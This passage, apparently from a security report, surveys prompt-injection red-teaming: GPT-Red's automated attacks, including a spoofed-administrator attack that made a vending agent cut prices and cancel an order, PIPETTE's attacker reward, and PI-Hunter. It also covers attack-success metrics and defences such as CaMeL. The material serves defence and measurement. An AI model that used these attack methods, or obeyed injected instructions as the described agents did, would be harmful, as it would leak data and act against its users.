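GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers on Slack. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red then used false metadata to pose as an administrator to the real agent. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell at that price, and cancelled another customer's order.

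No data left the company, but a state-backed group could use the same kind of preparation to steal some.

### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them, a method called adversarial training. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 resisted the attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning 95.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

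GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had trained against GPT-Red, and a foreign intelligence service would use its own attacks. Better evidence for that threat comes from scenarios and types of attack that OpenAI kept out of training. In those tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the group. These were hard cases that had fooled earlier models, and grading errors may account for some of the failures, but the model is still much weaker against unfamiliar attacks.

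OpenAI also replayed the successful human attacks from the Gray Swan contest, and none worked on GPT-5.6. But the contestants had written them for older models and couldn't revise them when they failed.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with earlier models, which differ from it in many ways, rather than with a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. GPT-5.5 had already been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the sixfold improvement added to some earlier hardening. OpenAI reports that training with GPT-Red did not affect the model's normal abilities.

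### Mode collapse

When an attacking model earns the same reward for every success, training tends to make it repeat whatever works, because a new trick is more likely to fail and earns nothing extra if it succeeds. This failure is called mode collapse. The attacker then produces thousands of successful injections that all exploit one weakness, and the defender learns to resist that trick while its other weaknesses go untested.

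GPT-Red's developers found that training an attacker against a single defender produced less varied attacks. They got more variety by using many defenders with different strengths, because no single trick worked equally well on all of them. Attacks that an early version found against one of nine defenders often failed against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

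*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) measured how training on automated attacks affects the defending model. The researchers ran two existing automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the 560 training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the model, one on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both on attacks that weren't in their training data.

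The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to break. The strongest unseen attack succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defender in three of the four combinations of model and training method. So a red team that reports more successful attacks hasn't necessarily given the developer more useful training data.

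PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they track it by differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

### How PIPETTE rewards new strategies

PIPETTE rewards its attacker for finding new ways to redirect an agent. After each successful attack, another model describes in general terms how it worked. The software turns these descriptions into lists of numbers and works out 32 basic strategies that, in combination, account for most of them. A grading model then rates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how fully the known strategies explain each new attack. The attacker receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

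bonus = success × (1 − explained)

Success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A successful attack rated 0.75 earns a bonus of 0.25, and one rated 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing, even if it is original. The software updates its list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker gains little by reusing one.

The defender then trains on the collected attacks. It learns to check whether the text it has just read contains instructions, and whether each tool call it plans serves the user's request. As in GPT-Red's training, it is rewarded for finishing the user's task without doing what the attacker wants. But a single reward for a long task doesn't show where the defender went wrong, so PIPETTE also scores each token the defender writes. The score compares how likely the token would be if the model were told to ignore the injection with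 how likely it would be if the model were told to obey it. This is possible only in training, when the developer knows which text is the injection.

Training the defender on attacks collected by PIPETTE made it more resistant than training it on either older collection with the same method. In the Qwen3-4B test above, the strongest unseen attack succeeded on 20% of tasks.

The table shows results for the complete method on three larger models. The attack columns show the share of 40 tasks in which at least one attack worked, with an automated search allowed up to 248 attempts per task. The normal-task columns show how many of 97 ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack. The earlier defences are Meta-SecAlign for the Llama model and SecOPD for the Qwen model.

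| Model | Attacked: no added defence | Attacked: earlier defence | Attacked: PIPETTE | Normal tasks: no added defence | Normal tasks: earlier defence | Normal tasks: PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 29.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 93.8% | 84.5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | – | 10.0% | 50.5% | – | 49.5% |

The earlier defences made the agents noticeably worse at ordinary work, and PIPETTE mostly avoided this. When attacked with the same search, though, the Qwen agent completed the user's task 90% of the time with PIPETTE, down from 97.5% without it.

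With only 40 tasks, one more successful attack raises the rate by 2.5 percentage points. The attacking model used in the search also had only 4 billion parameters, and a state could afford a far better one. PIPETTE searches for attacks only against the original model, so it can't find weaknesses that appear once the defender has changed. GPT-Red's self-play does search for these. He, Wang and colleagues also haven't checked the grading model against human judgement, so mode collapse is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for PISmith's poor results.

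### Finding text that someone has already planted

An injected email may still be in Marta's mailbox after a theft, and making the model more resistant wouldn't reveal it. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such text before it does harm.

PI-Hunter writes requests that an ordinary user might make, not injections. It first lists the agent's tools and the sources they read, then asks the agent to fetch and quote material from each source, such as recent unread mail. Another model reads the record of what the agent retrieved and did, and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. Over about ten rounds, PI-Hunter rewrites the requests to reach older or less obvious material. It temporarily blocks each injection it finds so that it can search for others.

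In one set of simulated tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tool found 83% of the sources that contained injections, compared with 26% for an AI agent that searched without this method. It identified 82% of the injected instructions, compared with 44% for the agent. About one in five of the sources it flagged contained no injection.

The results were weaker with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and weaker still when the agent had defences. PI-Hunter located 48% of the sources with no defence and 30% with a filter called PIGuard. Some of that drop may be harmless, because an injection that the filter removes can't reach the agent. But the injected text stays in the mailbox and could work if the company later changes its filter.

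He, Miculicich and colleagues haven't tested the tool on live systems, and they don't offer permanent fixes. At Marta's company, the search would also be risky, because the agent has to read an injection to reveal it and might obey it. The company should run the search on a copy of the mailbox, with every outbound channel closed. The search might still miss an email tuned to one question, as in the retrieval attack by Chang and colleagues, if none of the tool's requests were similar to that question.

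### What automated attackers miss

GPT-Red and PIPETTE both put the injection where the agent is certain to read it, so neither tests whether an assistant would retrieve the attacker's email. In the study by Chang and colleagues, untuned text always failed at that step. A firm that relied on such a test could overestimate the danger from a stranger's email.

The simulated tools and rules in Gray Swan's contest distort the results in both directions. A model or a stored response often stood in for a real tool. Contestants could read the conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, while a spy would have to find this out. But they could plant only one piece of text and couldn't follow up within a conversation, limits that a patient group wouldn't have.

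The developer also decides what counts as a success. GPT-Red earns its reward for reaching the goal it was given, so training doesn't encourage it to look for leaks that nobody listed. A check for secret text in outgoing messages would miss the recruitment tool's leak, in which an invitation revealed one bit of information.

A better-trained attacker can reduce this problem. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at NVIDIA on attack goals written in plain language. After training, the model was also more successful at goals that had been left out of the training. But somebody still has to think of and write each goal.

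Flaws in the surrounding software are a more serious gap. Because GPT-Red writes text or images into one place in an agent's input, it couldn't have found that the bank's server accepted an edited chat history, that Bing would forward Copilot's data, or that a mistake in file permissions gave ChatMate control of a sandbox. All three flaws would have remained even if the model had resisted every GPT-Red injection. Conversely, OpenAI's rebuilt contest has none of the safeguards of a finished product, so some attacks that succeed there would fail against a real one.

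This gap comes from how OpenAI set up GPT-Red's task and would not apply to every automated attacker. Cato's researchers used AI agents to study Copilot as a working product and found ways to get data out through Microsoft's servers. OpenAI also used findings from its 2025 attacker to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

The sonar firm can't use GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it for internal use, but the firm could run another automated attacker on the copy of its assistant. If that produced 1,000 successful emails, the red team should sort them by strategy before choosing which 40 to send. Forty versions of the same trick would test one weakness, and the web page, the mail filter and the monitoring team would face much the same attack each time. People would still have to choose the goal, get the live system to retrieve the emails and examine the software around the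 model.

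## FrontierBreach and the measurement of attack success

Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attack's defined goal. Published rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 range from 0.39% to 67.5%. These figures may all be correct, because the tests differ in what counts as an attempt, what the attacker may do and which defences are on.

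### Long office tasks with planted attacks

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, tests models on long tasks of the kind companies now give to agents, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The tasks come from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional work. PromptArmor uses software to plant an attack in each one.

The attacks are based on chains that PromptArmor's threat researchers discovered. The software generalises a chain so that it no longer depends on one product, then fits it into a new task. PromptArmor calls these chains "real-world", but criminals or spies may not have used them. Its attacks on Slack AI and Copilot Cowork, for example, were demonstrations.

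An attack may aim to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. The published rates combine all of these goals, so a rate of 10% doesn't mean that one attack in ten stole data. PromptArmor checks success by fixed rules instead of asking another model to judge, a method it calls deterministic verification. For data theft, such a rule might check whether an outgoing request contains a planted secret, much as the sonar firm checks for its canary numbers. This avoids the mistakes a model might make in judging, but it can miss a partial leak.

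The table shows nine of the 22 models, with PromptArmor's 95% margins of error:

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
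| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The first 21 models, which exclude Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 34.9%. Adjacent models near the top of the table are too close to rank with confidence, but the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 is probably real. Newer versions weren't always safer. Grok 4.7 did far better than Grok 4.5, at 33.3%, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, at 31.4%.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol seems inconsistent with OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI replayed the successful human attacks from Gray Swan's contest against GPT-5.6, and none worked. This contrast supports PromptArmor's argument that existing benchmarks rely on outdated attacks and simplified tasks. But the two tests also differ in their tasks, tools and settings, so the attacks may not explain the whole gap.

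PromptArmor sells AI security services, and the first advantage it lists for FrontierBreach is a high success rate against leading models, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work. A real attacker would do the same, so this isn't a flaw in a red-team test. But the rates apply to the attacks PromptArmor chose, not to the average malicious email.

*ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), from the security company Alice, found higher failure rates. It tested eight models as company agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. In FrontierBreach, only three of 22 models failed more than half the time. Some of the difference may come from FrontierBreach testing newer models, since Alice published three months earlier. But each company also wrote its own attacks, and "enterprise" can cover many different settings.

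PromptArmor's chart is also labeled "k=5", which could mean two things. In Anthropic's figures, k is the number of attempts the attacker gets, and an attack counts as successful if any attempt works. If PromptArmor uses k in the same way, a rate of 10% corresponds to about 2% per attempt. If it ran each case five times and averaged the results, 10% is the rate per attempt, and an attacker with five independent attempts would succeed about 41% of the time. The percentages fit either reading because each corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 210, which could be 210 cases or 42 cases run five times each.

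### Seven success rates for Claude Opus 5

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives prompt-injection results for several Claude models, including Opus 5, which is also in FrontierBreach.

One set of results comes from a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan built from its contests, selecting attacks that worked on several models. The other comes from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer ones. Anthropic reports the Shade results with and without its probes, which flag text returned by a tool if it looks like an injected instruction.

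| Test of Claude Opus 5 | What the rate counts | Probes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | One attempt | Off | 0.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | At least one success in 15 attempts | Off | 4.8% |
| Shade, coding | Successful attempts out of all attempts | Off | 2.68% |
| Shade, coding | Scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts | Off | 67.5% |
| Shade, coding | Successful attempts out of all attempts | On | 0.39% |
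| Shade, coding | Scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts | On | 27.5% |
| FrontierBreach | Cases at k=5 | Not applicable or not stated in the chart | 10.0% |

A salesperson could quote 0.39% and a critic 67.5%, and both would be describing the same model in the same 40 scenarios.

Even within Anthropic's card, the order of the models changes with the test. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the benchmark, where attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. In the coding test without probes, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and only 2.68% against Opus 5. A firm choosing a model for its coding agent would learn little from the benchmark result. (Fable 5.1 is no longer the latest version either, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November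 9.)

Comparing models from different companies is harder. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the best model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. All the models faced attacks from the same collection, which makes this one of the better comparisons available. But Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection-specific safeguards, while Anthropic understands that it tested other models through public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Anthropic's safety classifiers also redirected about 23% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older Claude model. This hardly affected the result, since attack success rates were similarly low for both models.

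OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. The second figure matters most for an office assistant, and it means that 2.87% of the indirect attacks worked. This doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is seven times easier to attack than Opus 5, whose figure was 0.4%, because OpenAI's figure comes from different attacks and scenarios than Anthropic's. A developer could raise its score by adding easy attacks to its test, or lower it by keeping only attacks that had worked on earlier models.

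VentureBeat reported in mid-2026 that Google's launch material for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number. The article also contrasts two published figures that are easy to confuse. One is a robustness score against known attacks on one type of application, and the other is the success rate per attempt of an adaptive attacker in 129 browser environments. Google's newer Gemini 4 models have the two lowest rates in FrontierBreach, but those rates don't show how the models would fare against Shade.

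### What persistence does to a small rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The attacker's chance of at least one success is therefore:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance. This tenfold increase matters a great deal if each attempt is an email to a real engineer, but very little if a program is attacking a rented copy.

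The same reasoning limits what a clean test can prove. If nothing leaked in n attempts, the true rate might still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, testers look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a successful attack, the success rate per attempt could be as high as about 1%, the 95% upper bound. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

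The sonar firm's red team sends only 40 emails. If none of them causes a leak, the upper bound on the leak rate per email is about 7%. At that rate, another 40 emails the following quarter would have a 95% chance of causing at least one leak, although the true rate may be much lower. To show that a 40-email campaign has less than a 10% chance of success, the firm would need about 1,140 trials without a leak. It could run these on its separate copy, but the result would cover the mail filter and the monitoring team only if the copy included them.

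### Attempts that affect one another

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Anthropic's Shade figures show how wrong this assumption can be. If each of the 200 attempts per scenario had the same 2.68% chance against Opus 5 without probes, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 99.6% of scenarios. They actually did so in 27 of the 40, or 67.5%.

The likely reason is that some scenarios were much easier than others. Suppose half of a company's workflows can never leak and each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average is 1%, and the formula predicts a leak in 63% of workflows after 100 attempts, but only about 43% would leak, all in the weak half. An average therefore overstates the risk for a randomly chosen workflow and understates it for a weak one. Testers should report results for each workflow, because an attacker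 who fails against one can move to another.

Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a defending model, either as separate tries or as a sequence in which it could read each result before writing the next attack. The sequence worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. The success rate of a first attempt is therefore a poor guide to how well such an attacker will do on later ones.

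A spy who emails a live assistant may learn almost nothing from a failed attempt, because nothing comes back. The spy would therefore do most of the learning on a copy of the assistant, and may have discarded hundreds of failed drafts before the first email reaches the sonar firm.

Mode collapse also breaks independence. An automated attacker may write 500 emails that all use one trick, a danger that Zorz (2026) also describes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Those emails may all succeed or all fail together. Testers who count them as 500 independent trials will report far too narrow a margin of error, and if no attack succeeds, the 3/n rule will make the result look much stronger than it is.

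Defenders can lower the attacker's chance of success by detecting the attack early. Suppose each email has a 1% chance of stealing a drawing and a separate 5% chance that someone reports it and the firm ends the campaign. Whichever happens first decides the outcome, and a report is five times as likely as a theft, so the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most about one in six, however many emails are planned. If the firm only deletes the reported email, the attacker loses a single attempt and can continue the campaign.

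Anthropic makes a similar point about Shade, which trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair objection to treating Shade's success rates as forecasts, but it is weaker for a state-backed group that can buy the product its target uses and practice on it, because only the final attempts need to be visible to the target.

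Independence matters for defences too. Claude Code's default mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But if attacks that get past the probes also tend to get past the classifier, the figure could be as high as 10%. The two layers check different things, which makes them less likely to miss the same attacks, but only a test with both switched on can measure how often they do.

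### What to state beside a rate

Suppose the sonar firm's red team sends its 40 emails and two of them get a canary number out. The rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6% to 17%. A useful report would put at least this much next to it:

| Condition | Example from the sonar firm |
|---|---|
| Attempts allowed | 40 emails in twelve weeks, after unlimited practice on a copy |
| Attacker's knowledge | The project's name, two engineers' names and a few typical questions, with no access to the assistant's logs |
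| Defences switched on | The mail filter, the assistant's injection filter and the web page's normal limits on outside servers |
| Data at stake | Restricted sonar designs, represented by false drawings |
| Whether anyone noticed | One engineer reported an email in week five; the monitoring team raised no alert |

The report should also say what counts as an attempt. If the assistant retrieved only ten of the 40 emails, two leaks give a success rate of 5% per email sent but 20% per email read. The rate per email sent describes the danger from an outsider who can only guess at the engineers' questions, while the rate per email read is closer to the danger from someone who knows them. In FrontierBreach and most other model tests, the attack is already part of the task, so their rates are more like the rate per email read.

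Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, recorded more of this detail by following a canary token through 950 runs with five models. Wang tracked whether an agent saw the malicious text, stored it, passed it on and acted on it. Tracking these four stages showed where each attack stopped, which a single success rate would not have done. Every model saw the text every time, so all the differences in safety arose at later stages. Claude, for instance, dropped the injection when it wrote its summary to memory.

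Test reports can easily understate how much the simulated attacker knew. GPT-Red, for example, often receives the probabilities the defending model gave to each token, which an outsider attacking a finished office assistant would rarely have. The web-agent benchmark *WASP* (2025) criticises earlier tests for either giving the attacker too much power or using unrealistic scenarios. Such tests can still be useful, but readers need to know which choice the testers made to judge whether the measured success rate is too high or too low for a real attacker.

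"Noticed" also needs a definition. In its contest, Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. An agent that sent out a secret file and then mentioned it would count as a failed attack, even though the file had leaked. For data theft, the report should therefore give the leak rate first, then say how many leaks the user noticed, how many the monitoring team noticed, how quickly each noticed them, and how many nobody noticed.

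Some testers measure cost instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. The jailbreaks sought help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, so the prices don't apply to data theft. The method would still suit data theft, because a price includes money spent on failed attempts and on learning how to attack the model, which a success rate leaves out. The testers would have to report how much they spent before giving up, since a state could afford to continue.

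## From a red-team finding to a hardening decision

Hardening means changing a system so that an attack fails or does less harm. The sonar firm can't tell from an overall success rate what to change, because the fault could lie in the assistant's search, its model or the web page that displays its answers. The firm needs a separate success rate for each step.

Suppose the red team takes an email that leaked a canary number and replays it on the separate copy of the assistant, with 2,000 questions about the sonar project. The search returns the email for 600 questions (30%), and the model obeys it in 60 of those cases (10%). In 30 of the 60 (50%), the browser sends the number to the red team's server. In the other 30, the model garbles the image address. The chance that one question causes a leak is therefore:

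0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.015, or 1.5%

But the email stays in the mailbox, and engineers keep asking questions. Across 100 such questions, the repeated-attempts formula gives about a 78% chance of at least one leak. A filter that stops 90% of attempts would lower the leak rate per question to 0.15% and the chance of at least one leak in 100 questions to about 14%.

These figures depend on the formula's assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. That assumption probably doesn't hold for the filter, which is likely to give the same result each time it checks the same email. A group that has bought the same filter can test emails against it until one gets through. The chance of a leak is then 78% again, as if the firm had no filter.

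The table compares some changes the firm could make. The figures are invented, like the finding, and keep the assumption of independence.

| Change | Chance per question | Chance over 100 questions | What the engineers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 78% | Nothing |
| A model that obeys injections half as often | 0.75% | 53% | Little, if the model works as well otherwise |
| Outside mail searched only on request (one question in five) | 0.3% | 26% | Some answers that depend on a supplier's email |
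| A filter that stops 90% of attempts | 0.15% | 14% | Genuine emails that the filter blocks by mistake |
| Images only from approved servers | 0% by this route | 0% by this route | Pictures from other websites |
| Restricted designs removed from the assistant | 0% for those designs | 0% for those designs | Answers about the designs |

Limiting images to approved servers is the best tradeoff here, since engineers rarely need outside images in an answer. But it blocks only one way to steal data, and Microsoft's successive fixes to Copilot show how easily researchers can find another.

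### Restricting what the assistant reads

An assistant can't leak a file that it can't open, however persuasive the prompt injection is. Narrowing its access is therefore the most dependable way to protect the files it can no longer open, but it is often also the most inconvenient for users.

Separating outside content has fewer drawbacks. NVIDIA suggests leaving external email out of the normal search or making it a separate source. For shared documents, users could choose whether to search their own files, colleagues' files or everything. A company can also keep official documents, such as staff policies, in a collection that few people can change. NVIDIA admits that limiting who can add text is hard when the product's purpose is to read that text, as with an assistant that summarises the day's mail.

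David C relays a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger may not open the sonar designs, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email may not open them either. This would stop the attack in the finding, but it would also stop Ines from using the assistant to check whether a supplier's new part fits a restricted drawing. The rule also depends on knowing who wrote the text, which is hard if an attacker has taken over a colleague's mailbox.

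### Blocking outbound requests

Besides the list of approved image servers, NVIDIA recommends showing a link's full address before the browser opens it, or making the user copy the address by hand. As a last resort, the application can display everything as plain text.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested several defences on an agent that held a secret token and had to summarise a web page. GPT-4o refused every openly worded request on the page to send the token away. Requests reworded to look like a routine part of the task succeeded in 40% of trials, and the best wordings succeeded in every trial.

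They then compared defences on a small Llama model:

| Defence | Reworded attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Web page in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a published training method | 32.5% |
| List of approved destinations | 0% |
| Separate models for planning and reading | 0% |

The differences among the top three rows are small enough to be due to chance. SecAlign did stop a standard injection of the type its developers trained it to resist, so the researchers had set it up properly.

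Rahman and Kim point out that the zero for approved destinations follows from the rule itself, because the agent can't send anything to an address that isn't on the list. A guard that searched outgoing data for the token was much weaker, missing it every time the model used an encoding the researchers hadn't prepared the guard for. The models were mostly small or old, and each agent took only one step, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. Checking where data goes should still work better than trying to recognise what it contains.

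A list of destinations is less useful for an agent that has to browse the open web. OpenAI offers ChatGPT users an optional Lockdown Mode in which browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off some features for which OpenAI can't give a strong enough guarantee. Outside this mode, OpenAI checks the links its agents open, with the narrower aim of preventing the agents from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL. The page behind the link may still contain false or harmful instructions.

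### Approval, filters and training

Human approval works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, so this doesn't prove carelessness. In a more worrying test, described by the developer blog Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

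Tiredness is a plausible explanation for the decline, although Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour automation, since people use its agent more when it interrupts them less. According to Hyrax, users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read a whole plan more carefully than a single command. The sonar firm should therefore ask for approval rarely, and show the person exactly what data would leave and where it would go.

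Filters can perform much better in a fixed test than against an attacker who adapts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an attacking model that rewrote each injection up to six times, using only feedback on whether the attacks had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the filter PIGuard stopped every standard attack but let 28% of the adapted ones succeed. For another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

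With PIGuard or a similar filter, the agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed text the agents needed. The filters gave the least protection when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. An injection can then be one more item on the list, so it doesn't look like an attack. With PIGuard, 54.2% of attacks on such tasks succeeded, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything.

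Model training disrupts users the least. Adversarial training of the kind OpenAI did with GPT-Red can greatly reduce how often a model obeys an attacker's instructions, and it may not require people to change how they work. Like a filter, it can't guarantee protection against attacks that use new wording.

### Designs in which untrusted text can't choose actions

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent meet no more than two of Willison's three conditions within one session. Meta widens the third condition, the outbound channel, to include any change the agent can make to a system.

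Meta's example is an agent that manages a user's email. The designer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, give it no private data, or have it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. An agent that has to meet all three conditions should have supervision, such as human approval.

The rule is easy to use in a meeting, but a team can misapply it by overlooking an outbound channel. The sonar assistant meets all three conditions because its web page loads outside images, but a team could count only two, since the assistant itself only displays answers. Meta also warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

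Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to build such an agent, each of which gives up some flexibility:

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
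|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | If the attacker is the user, choose an action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what a call contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong |
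| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and has no tools | Make the extracted text wrong |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the search or tool call made before the deletion |

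Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed CaMeL, the best-known system that writes a program in advance. *CaMeLoT* and other later papers describe how it works. Suppose Marta asks her assistant to send the delivery dates in the supplier's latest email to Jan in planning:

1. A planning model sees Marta's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the dates and sends them to Jan.
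2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the dates.
3. The interpreter tags each piece of data with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in the email might make the dates wrong, but it can't add a message to the attacker, because the program is already written. If the second model also had Marta's private notes in its input, an injection could make it copy them into the text for Jan. The tags let the policy refuse to send that text if Jan isn't allowed to read the notes.

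*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to others. Across five models, with 949 attacks on each, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent pasted outside text into its request to another, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned accordingly. Making agents pass outside data separately from instructions stopped these attacks too.

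On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL's protection lowered the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also much slower than filters and other light defences, and attributes this partly to the long programs CaMeL writes. In tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of five models.

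CaMeL can still leak private data if a program uses that data to choose between two actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which an attacker learns one bit by seeing which action the program took. The data's tags don't prevent this, because the data itself never leaves the system. The recruitment tool that sent invitations only to high scorers had the same weakness.

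### Fixing the model or containing it

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. OpenAI seemed to agree in December 2025, when it wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point to image recognition, where more than a decade of research hasn't stopped attackers from fooling models with slightly altered pictures.

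The case for fixing the model rests on how quickly models have improved. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that most attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the model refuse. It compares an agent to a customer service worker, whom dishonest customers will sometimes mislead. Companies still employ these workers but limit the refunds they can give. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person.

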